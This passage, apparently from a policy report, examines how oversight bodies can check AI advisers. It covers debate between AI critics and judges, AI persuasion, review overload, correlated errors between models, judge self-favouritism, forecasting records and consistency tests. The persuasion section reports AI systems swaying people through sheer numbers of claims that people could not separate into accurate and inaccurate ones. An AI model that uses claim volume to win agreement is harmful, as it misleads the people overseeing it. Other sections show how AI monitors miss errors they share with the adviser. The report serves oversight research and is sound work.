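| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it.

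The Gemini pair is encouraging for anyone with weak tools. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it still made good use of the stronger model's criticism. Puzzles suit this kind of checking because a critic can point to a square in the grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. A critic of the heating report could point to a scheme with 65% take-up, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the scheme was comparable.

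Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points (a higher detection rate), while they rejected right answers about as often as before (a similar false alarm rate). A second round of argument made no difference, and neither did a second adviser who argued for an answer without criticising anyone else's.

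Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they describe their explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not test questions without a definite answer. Their explanation still suggests a cheap procedure for a scrutiny body. The body would commission one independent critique of each report from a strong model and require staff to check the critique's objections against the evidence. A reviewer who wrote only that "the adviser expects 90% take-up and the critic expects 70%" would be doing what the unsuccessful judges did. Before relying on the procedure, the body could test whether the critic is better than its staff at finding known errors in old reports.

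### Persuasion without checking

Judges who can't check a claim have to go by how convincing the argument is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how convincing AI systems can be. People rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

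On a 100-point scale, the AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers. In a separate experiment, in which people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, but no individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

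The researchers traced the advantage to quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuasiveness closely followed the number of claims, and followed the number of accurate claims less closely.

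People could hardly tell their partner's accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The partner's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So a reviewer's sense that a report is well supported may mostly reflect how many claims it makes, and the invented heating report makes 400.

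The result may not apply directly to reviewers. Participants were members of the public who chatted for about 14 minutes about political positions, on which someone can change their mind without making a mistake. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, 5.4 points instead of 7.0, so expertise may give some protection. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. That fading may not help a scrutiny body, because a reviewer's opinion matters most in the week when the body decides.

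In debate, an equally persuasive opponent answers the adviser's case, which may be why two opposed AI advocates helped Carro and colleagues' participants while a single one did not. Most scrutiny bodies hear only the department's side. Those without a critic could at least limit the length of the adviser's case. The experiment suggests that this would reduce an AI system's persuasiveness to about that of a very good human advocate. Reviewers would still have to look up the claims that matter, because a length limit would not make the remaining claims more accurate.

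### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies already deal with AI output on a scale that scrutiny bodies have yet to face. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. By April 2026, AI tools had written about 90% of them, and the average active developer's output had doubled.

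The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose about ninefold.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a reviewer approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and to have checked the extra pull requests quickly.

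Results nevertheless held up on the measures He and colleagues could observe. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that undid an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The acceptance rate is particularly hard to interpret because reviewers had become more lenient or been replaced by software.

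One possible explanation is that automated review and testing caught most of what people used to catch. Another is that human review had never caught many serious errors. The figures are consistent with both. Either way, a government would take a bigger risk by copying the company, because engineers can usually spot a bad change quickly and undo it in minutes. A government that ends a heating payment learns about the consequences after a winter, when it can't reverse them.

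Similarly, in public software projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. A separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than code written by people.

The extra volume may also weaken the review of work done without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter since early 2024. As signs of AI use increased, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, and the rate for code without any sign of AI fell to about the same level as for AI-written code. If policy reviewers responded the same way, a department that still wrote its own proposals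 would get a more superficial review because other departments were using AI to write theirs.

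## Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Reviewers who receive more reports than they can read could have rival models work out each answer again, and read only the reports on which the models disagree. Ministers would then act on agreed answers that hardly anyone had examined. If two models often make the same mistake, some of those answers will be wrong, and comparing the models will not reveal the errors.

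### What agreement is worth

Suppose the adviser and its rival are each wrong on 10% of questions, and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that one model is no more likely to be wrong when the other is, then both are wrong on 1% of questions (10% of 10%) and both are right on 81% (90% of 90%). They agree on 82% of questions, and about 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. A minister who acted only on agreed answers would face about an eighth of the original risk of acting on a wrong answer.

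Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make together more often than chance would produce. The usual measure is a number called ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two systems always err together. If each model is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both models are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The correlation also raises the chance that both are right by 4.5 points, to 85.5%. About 6% of the answers they agree on are then wrong. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

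| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Both right | Models disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 828 | 144 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 855 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 882 | 36 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

If reviewers investigate every disagreement between the models, they examine 90 of the adviser's 100 mistakes when the models' errors are independent, but only 45 when the correlation is 0.5. The correlation also halves the number of disagreements, which reviewers could easily take as a sign that the advice is good.

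### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

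Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed.

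Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning that anyone might have. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero degrees, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They did not think the shared mistakes they examined came from an unclear specification.

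Two models' errors can be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each is wrong on half of the other 200, independently of the other model. Each model is then wrong on 100 questions, or 10%. Both are wrong on 50, five times the 10 expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000 questions, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

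Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They obtained 48 usable programs, written in three programming languages by models from several developers. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

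Majority voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times, and about 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Correlated errors reduce the value of a second and third opinion, but in this case most of that value remained. A missile program is an unusually favourable case, though, because every input has one right answer and the versions rarely got it wrong.

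### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It compares the answers of 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another. In the second collection, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the first collection, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

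Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option would attract people too, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as though they shared an error. The 60% figure also lowers the estimate above, which assumed that two wrong models always give the same answer. If they match 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, then the models agree in 33 of the 55 cases where both are wrong, and about 3.7% of agreed answers are wrong.

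Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper's measure adjusts for this. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually do so on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, a simple version of the measure gives them a score of 0.5. The full version also takes account of which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the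 scores rose with accuracy.

Both studies are from the first half of 2025, and models have changed a lot since. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two replies in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

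For an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives about a 5% chance that two models are wrong when they agree, compared with 8% for one model alone and less than 1% for two independent models that agree. A majority vote of all three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average of 92%. On a second collection, about the safety of replies, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average model 71%.

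Hossain and colleagues also checked whether difficulty explained the correlation among the strong models. Adjusting for how hard a group of weaker models found each pair barely changed the correlation on the first collection and lowered it only slightly on the second. This suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though some questions may be hard for strong models in ways that don't show up in weaker models' results.

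Correlations between pairs of models' errors can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17. That was more than twice as many as Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct answer to those problems.

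Estimates such as the heating payment's take-up rate aren't chosen from a list of options, so what matters is whether models err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is loose. An event that surprises everyone would also push all forecasters' errors the same way.

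*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates made by 15 small models. Different models' errors had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.59. Under the standard formula, n correlated estimates are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so 30 estimates are worth about 1.65. By this measure, a scrutiny body that averaged 30 such models' estimates of a take-up rate would learn less than from two independent estimates.

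### Eight versions of one model

The easiest way to get a second answer is to ask the same model again with different instructions. Louise Yorke of University College London tested this in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) by having GPT-4o sort 1,200 UK Prime Minister's Questions from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics. She used eight configurations, which varied in whether they included worked examples and whether they required the model to reason before answering. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%.

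All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, and for 191 of those, or 21%, the label differed from the human coders' choice. If eight models had each been wrong 30% of the time with independent errors, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.1% of the time. The configurations agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human coders. Repetition did little to correct some consistent differences. The coders had filed 60 questions under public lands, and 92% of the labels the configurations gave those questions were something else.

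The human labels are judgements too. When an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial trouble, the coders filed the question under law and crime, while three GPT-4o configurations chose social welfare. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably match the coders more often, but agreement among its configurations would still come from one model.

According to Yorke, a guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. This is a sensible way to find unstable answers, but it will miss an error the model makes every time. Yorke reviewed 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI systems and found that they do not consistently ask organisations to report shared errors.

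### A single tool related to the adviser

Many scrutiny bodies will have one AI tool instead of a panel of rivals, and it may come from the same developer as the adviser. For example, a department might draft a rule with Gemini, and the office reviewing it might also use Gemini. The tool would then be likely to approve the adviser's mistakes, for the same reason that two related models agree on a wrong answer.

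Kim and colleagues measured this by scoring models against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. The judges scored models weaker than themselves too high, especially models from the same developer, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they shared the mistake. They scored more accurate models too low, because a judge that has the wrong answer will mark a right one as wrong. A scrutiny body whose tool is weaker than the adviser would pass the mistakes that the two systems share and raise false alarms where the adviser is right and the tool is wrong.

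Judges may also favour familiar work even when they aren't comparing it with an answer of their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 other models. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own.

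Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated favouritism from quality by having different judges assess the same answers. They tested four families of freely available models and collected 9,312 verdicts. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Much of the effect correlated with how predictable the judge found the text, so removing the adviser's name from a report would probably not prevent it.

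Other comparisons found little or no favouritism. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a GPT judge and a Claude judge ranked five systems in the same order. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for the judge's own model family in tests with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The PULSE judges had reference answers, which may partly explain the difference from studies that found favouritism. If so, a related tool is safer for checking a claim against a cited passage than for deciding whether a take-up estimate is reasonable.

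Adding a second tool from the same family is a weak remedy. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), having another model from the same family audit a judge model's verdicts recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias. Models from other families could do better, but the best choice depended on the type of bias.

### Making rivals less alike

The evidence suggests that choosing a model from a different developer modestly reduces shared errors. Chen measured average error correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between models from different families and 0.40 to 0.53 within families. Hossain and colleagues found no clear difference, with 0.42 between strong models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Products from different companies may also use the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87%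 of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. A scrutiny body should therefore ask suppliers which underlying model they use.

A weaker rival's errors may be more independent of the adviser's. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models and small, freely available ones had an error correlation of only 0.07, but the small ones were right just 66% of the time. If two models have error rates p and q and an error correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]. The table applies this formula to an adviser that is wrong on 80 of 1,000 questions.

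| Rival | Adviser's mistakes that the rival disputes | Right answers that the rival disputes | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (92% right, ρ = 0.56) | 32 | 32 | about 5.1% |
| Weak (66% right, ρ = 0.07) | 44 | 304 | about 5.5% |

When a rival agrees with the adviser, the answer is about equally reliable whichever rival is used. The weak rival exposes more of the adviser's mistakes, but staff would have to investigate 348 disagreements instead of 64 to find them.

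Different data may help more than a different model, because rivals that use the same records share any flaws in those records. If the government's files omit poor households that have never claimed benefits, each rival will undercount the people who need the heating payment. The body could have one rival use a household survey instead, which would include some of the missing families.

It could also change the method. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a small test of this idea, in which models translated programming tasks into precise formal statements. When two statements in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two statements were in different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

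A conventional simulation would differ much more from a language model. It applies the written benefit rules to a sample of households, and bodies such as CBO have long built such models. It is unlikely to misread the income test as a language model might. But an analyst usually enters the take-up rate, perhaps from the same published studies that the adviser learned from. For that assumption, the simulation might be no more independent than another AI system.

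### Measuring shared mistakes

A scrutiny body can measure how similar two systems' mistakes are by giving both the same questions with known answers, preferably ones whose answers the models could not have seen in training. Suppose it uses 200 questions, and the adviser and the rival each get 20 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on two of the same questions on average. If both are wrong on 11 (5.5%), the formula gives a correlation of 0.5. Staff should also record how often the two gave the same wrong answer, because different wrong answers would show up as disagreements.

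This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 mistakes by the adviser. The rival was wrong on 11 of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, and the correlation from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. The test also needs more questions as advisers improve. To observe 20 mistakes by an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time, the body would need about 2,000 questions. It could use harder questions to get more errors, but the correlation on those may differ from that on ordinary work.

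A low average correlation across all questions can also hide shared mistakes on the questions that matter. Hossain and colleagues altered some answer keys so that the right answer was one that a group of biased judges tended to reject. The majority vote became less reliable, but the overall correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally suggest greater independence. A scrutiny body should therefore test each type of claim separately. Two models might rarely make the same arithmetic mistake but both overestimate take-up whenever a form replaces an automatic payment.

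## Can an adviser be judged by its past results?

If a scrutiny body has collected questions with known answers to see whether two systems make the same mistakes, it could also use them to judge the adviser. Patients rely on surgeons whose technique they can't assess, because the hospital has records of how earlier operations turned out. Goldman thought a novice's best evidence about an expert might be the expert's past record. A good enough record might let a minister act on the heating report even if no reviewer could follow its reasoning.

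An adviser's past results can be used to estimate how often it is wrong, but they don't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong, which is what a meaningful check must do. Even the estimate is useful only if it is based on enough results, on similar questions, from the system the department uses now.

### How many results a record needs

Suppose a minister would rely on an adviser that is right 80% of the time but not on one that is right 70% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of resolved predictions, meaning predictions whose outcome somebody has since checked, that it takes to tell them apart:

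n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The lower rate, p₀, is 0.7 and the higher rate, p₁, is 0.8. Using 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when the adviser is really right 70% of the time. Using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of recognising an adviser that is right 80% of the time. The top line comes to 1.234. Dividing that by 0.1 gives 12.34, and squaring the result gives about 152.

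An adviser that is right 70% of the time would get about 105 of 150 predictions right, and would rarely get 116 or more. One that is right 80% of the time would get about 120 right, and would get at least 116 about four times in five. Telling apart advisers with other accuracy rates would take very different numbers of predictions.

| Lower rate | Higher rate | Resolved predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
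| 70% | 90% | about 33 |
| 70% | 80% | about 150 |
| 90% | 95% | about 240 |
| 98% | 99% | about 1,300 |

The last row is the relevant one for very good advisers. An adviser that is wrong 1% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is wrong 2% of the time, but confirming the difference takes about 1,300 results.

A government that made three reforms a year on the scale of the heating payment would need 50 years to produce 150 results. After ten results, the minister could easily trust the wrong adviser. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of getting seven or fewer right.

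Each reform involves many predictions, so reviewers could count predictions instead of reforms. But predictions about the same reform tend to be right or wrong together. By the formula for correlated estimates, 150 predictions whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones.

CBO publishes hundreds of cost estimates a year, but few of them can be compared with actual results. Elmendorf (2013), then its director, explained why in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections*. Congress never enacts most of the bills, and it often amends the others after the estimate. Even when a bill becomes law unchanged, its effect may be a small part of a large account, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. He gave a few examples where a comparison was possible.

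| What CBO estimated | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, 2003 law, costs through 2013 | $552 billion | $358 billion |
| Recovery Act spending, 2009–2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion |
| Spectrum auctions, 1997 law | about $25 billion | about a third less |
| Spectrum auctions, 2005 law | about $25 billion | about 30% more |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, through 2012 | $199 billion | $208 billion |

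CBO was right in two of these five cases if "right" means within 10%, and in all five if it means within 40%. Anyone scoring an adviser therefore has to set the margin before the results come in, or the adviser's supporters and critics will each choose their own.

### A verdict that took four years

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 changed Part D, the drug benefit in Medicare, which is the federal health insurance for older Americans. The act required the government to negotiate some drug prices, required manufacturers to pay rebates if their prices rose faster than inflation, and capped what patients pay in a year. In September 2022 CBO projected that these provisions would together reduce deficits by $129 billion from 2022 to 2031.

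Private insurers run the Part D drug plans and submit bids each year based on their expected costs. In October 2024 CBO reported that plan costs for 2025 would rise by 42%, rather than the 26% it had projected, and that this would add $10 billion to $20 billion to federal spending that year. In February 2026 it raised its projection of Part D spending for 2026 to 2035 by $0.6 trillion, after insurers' bids implied a further 35% rise. Three Republican committee chairmen demanded an explanation in a letter of 20 May, published by the House Budget Committee (2026).

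In its reply, *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D*, CBO accepted that the original estimate had been wrong. Price negotiation and rebates had saved less than it expected, and the cap had cost much more because patients used more drugs than expected. Almost four years after the law passed, CBO projects that the three provisions will together increase deficits over the same ten years, instead of reducing them as it first estimated.

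Even this is provisional, because the ten years run until 2031 and negotiated prices in Part D began only in 2026 (CBO, 2026).

What CBO's revision shows about the act is also disputed. In the House Budget Committee press release *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats’ Drug Pricing* (2026), the chairmen, who are one side of the dispute, treat the revision as proof that the act "fails to deliver the savings Democrats promised". One of them calls the act's policies the major driver of higher spending, while the background notes attribute the whole increase, which they put at $700 billion, to the act. The chairmen's May letter also compared CBO's expectation of "roughly 5 percent" cost growth with three years of actual growth, without making clear which year the expectation was for. For 2025, at least, CBO had projected 26%.

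The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a research group that favours lower deficits, interprets the same figures differently. CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* estimates that the redesign will cost $200 billion to $300 billion through 2031, compared with CBO's first estimate of $30 billion. It attributes the rest of the increase to other causes, including inflation, new weight-loss drugs and insurers' fear of tariffs on medicines. It also counts a fourth provision, which blocked an earlier rule on drug rebates and which CBO had expected to save $122 billion. With that included, CRFB thinks the act's drug policies probably still save money overall.

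Even CRFB's range depends on a guess that CBO meant between 50% and 80% of the increase when it called the redesign the "leading driver" of insurers' higher bids. Data on patients will not soon settle how much the redesign contributed. Bettelheim (2026), in *Medicare drug coverage faces an ominous spending outlook*, reports that more than one in five enrollees reached the $2,000 cap in 2025, which is consistent with the cap being the cause. But spending also grew by double digits across several classes of drug, with the largest increases in treatments for cancer and diabetes.

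This doesn't necessarily mean CBO is a poor estimator. A good estimator that aims for the middle of the range, as CBO does, should often be too low and about as often too high. In 2003, CBO overestimated the cost of Part D by roughly 35%. Lowering its 2022 estimate of the redesign's cost to correct for that record would have made the error worse.

Some forecasts take even longer to check. In 2020 Congress passed the No Surprises Act, which limits unexpected medical bills. In June 2026 CBO said that the law "might not have the effects that CBO anticipated" and asked for more research (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CBO asks for more No Surprises research*). A department that had taken advice from an AI system in 2020 or 2022 would have replaced it several times by now, so the track record would belong to a system it no longer used.

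### How AI forecasters score

Forecasting tournaments produce results much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with questions about how published statistics will move and others taken from prediction markets. A new system typically has at least 225 resolved questions about statistics within about ten days, more than the 150 a minister would need.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them, and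 it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

The market questions have another weakness. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so a system can score well just by repeating it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price by August 2026, and that none had beaten it after correction for the 527 tests. An adviser would have no such price to repeat when forecasting the take-up of a proposed heating payment.

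Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run four quarterly comparisons of AI systems and professionals on the same questions. Its review of the evidence to May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems in all four, the last covering spring 2025. But on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with one of the AI forecasting firms, compares such wins to exhibition results.

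The best AI forecasters are therefore probably close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. For a scrutiny body, whether its own questions resolve that quickly matters more than whether the AI forecasters are slightly ahead or behind.

### Which policy questions resemble tournament questions

Entrants in the September cup had to predict the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Some questions in government are much like these, such as what next quarter's unemployment rate will be, when parliament will pass a bill, or how many claims there will be next month under an existing benefit. They all have a fixed date, an agreed source for the answer and a long history of similar events.

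Recommendations depend on a different sort of question, about what would happen if the government did something. For the heating payment, the question is how many households would claim it if they had to fill in a form instead of being paid automatically. If ministers keep the automatic payment, nobody will ever know the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still placed the systems below top superforecasters.

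A correct conditional forecast may not be enough either. Suppose governments usually introduce claim forms when money is short, and more poor households fall into debt in those years anyway. A forecaster could correctly predict more debt in countries that introduce forms, although the forms did not cause it. An AI system could separate the effect of the forms from that of the money shortage by forecasting debt under every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. Astral Codex Ten mentions at least one company that tries something similar, but cites no study of how well it works.

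How long questions take to resolve also matters. The cup's questions resolve within four months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. The long-term questions, which were the reason for the exercise, may take decades to resolve.

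### Asking the same question in altered forms

Some tests of an adviser don't require waiting to see how its advice turns out. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for contradictions among a system's answers when nobody can judge whether the answers are right. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his file.

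Reviewers could do this with the heating report. The adviser predicts that 90% of the 4 million poorer households will claim. Suppose half of them are pensioners, and that in separate sessions the adviser predicts take-up of 92% among pensioners and 78% among the rest. Those answers imply 85% overall, so 600,000 households would miss out, more than the 500,000 allowed. The reviewers can tell that at least one of the three predictions is wrong without knowing anything about take-up. They could also check whether the recommendation changes when they swap the order of the options or mention that the minister prefers one.

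A contradiction proves there is a mistake, but consistent answers prove very little, because they may all follow from the same mistaken assumption. Later work on repeated answers shows the same problem. Yorke's configurations of GPT-4o, for example, all gave the same label in many cases where the human coders had not chosen it.

Contradictions are also a poor reason to dismiss an adviser altogether. Fluri and colleagues could find them regardless of how well the system performed, and a chess engine that misjudges a mirrored board may still beat every human player. Reviewers should ask whether the contradiction affects a decisive assumption, such as the 85% here.

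### Past cases and planted errors

A scrutiny body could also give the adviser an old proposal, with only the information available at the time, and compare its prediction with what happened. But the adviser may have read about the outcome in training. A system trained in 2026 has probably seen that Part D spending rose much faster than CBO expected, and asking it to ignore this doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in accuracy scores when models had to pretend they didn't know the outcome. Search tools can also reveal the outcome, because an article with an old date may contain later edits. The review concludes that several claims of AI matching superforecasters relied on tests of this kind, and that one of those claims did not hold up on different questions.

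Reviewers could use only cases that ended after the adviser's training data did, but for a model trained a few months ago, those are all short-term cases. They could test an older model on longer cases, but they would then be measuring the adviser's predecessor. The best material may be results that the government has never published, such as the claim rates from a local pilot that ended years ago. Even these cases would not be typical, because officials tend to measure the schemes whose outcomes are easiest to measure.

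Staff can also avoid the wait by planting errors. They might duplicate 300,000 household records in the file they give the adviser, or include a withdrawn study, and see whether the adviser notices. They could also invent a population with a take-up rule that only they know, and ask the adviser to work out the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing something like this with Freeciv, a strategy game. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see its effect, which no government can do with a country.

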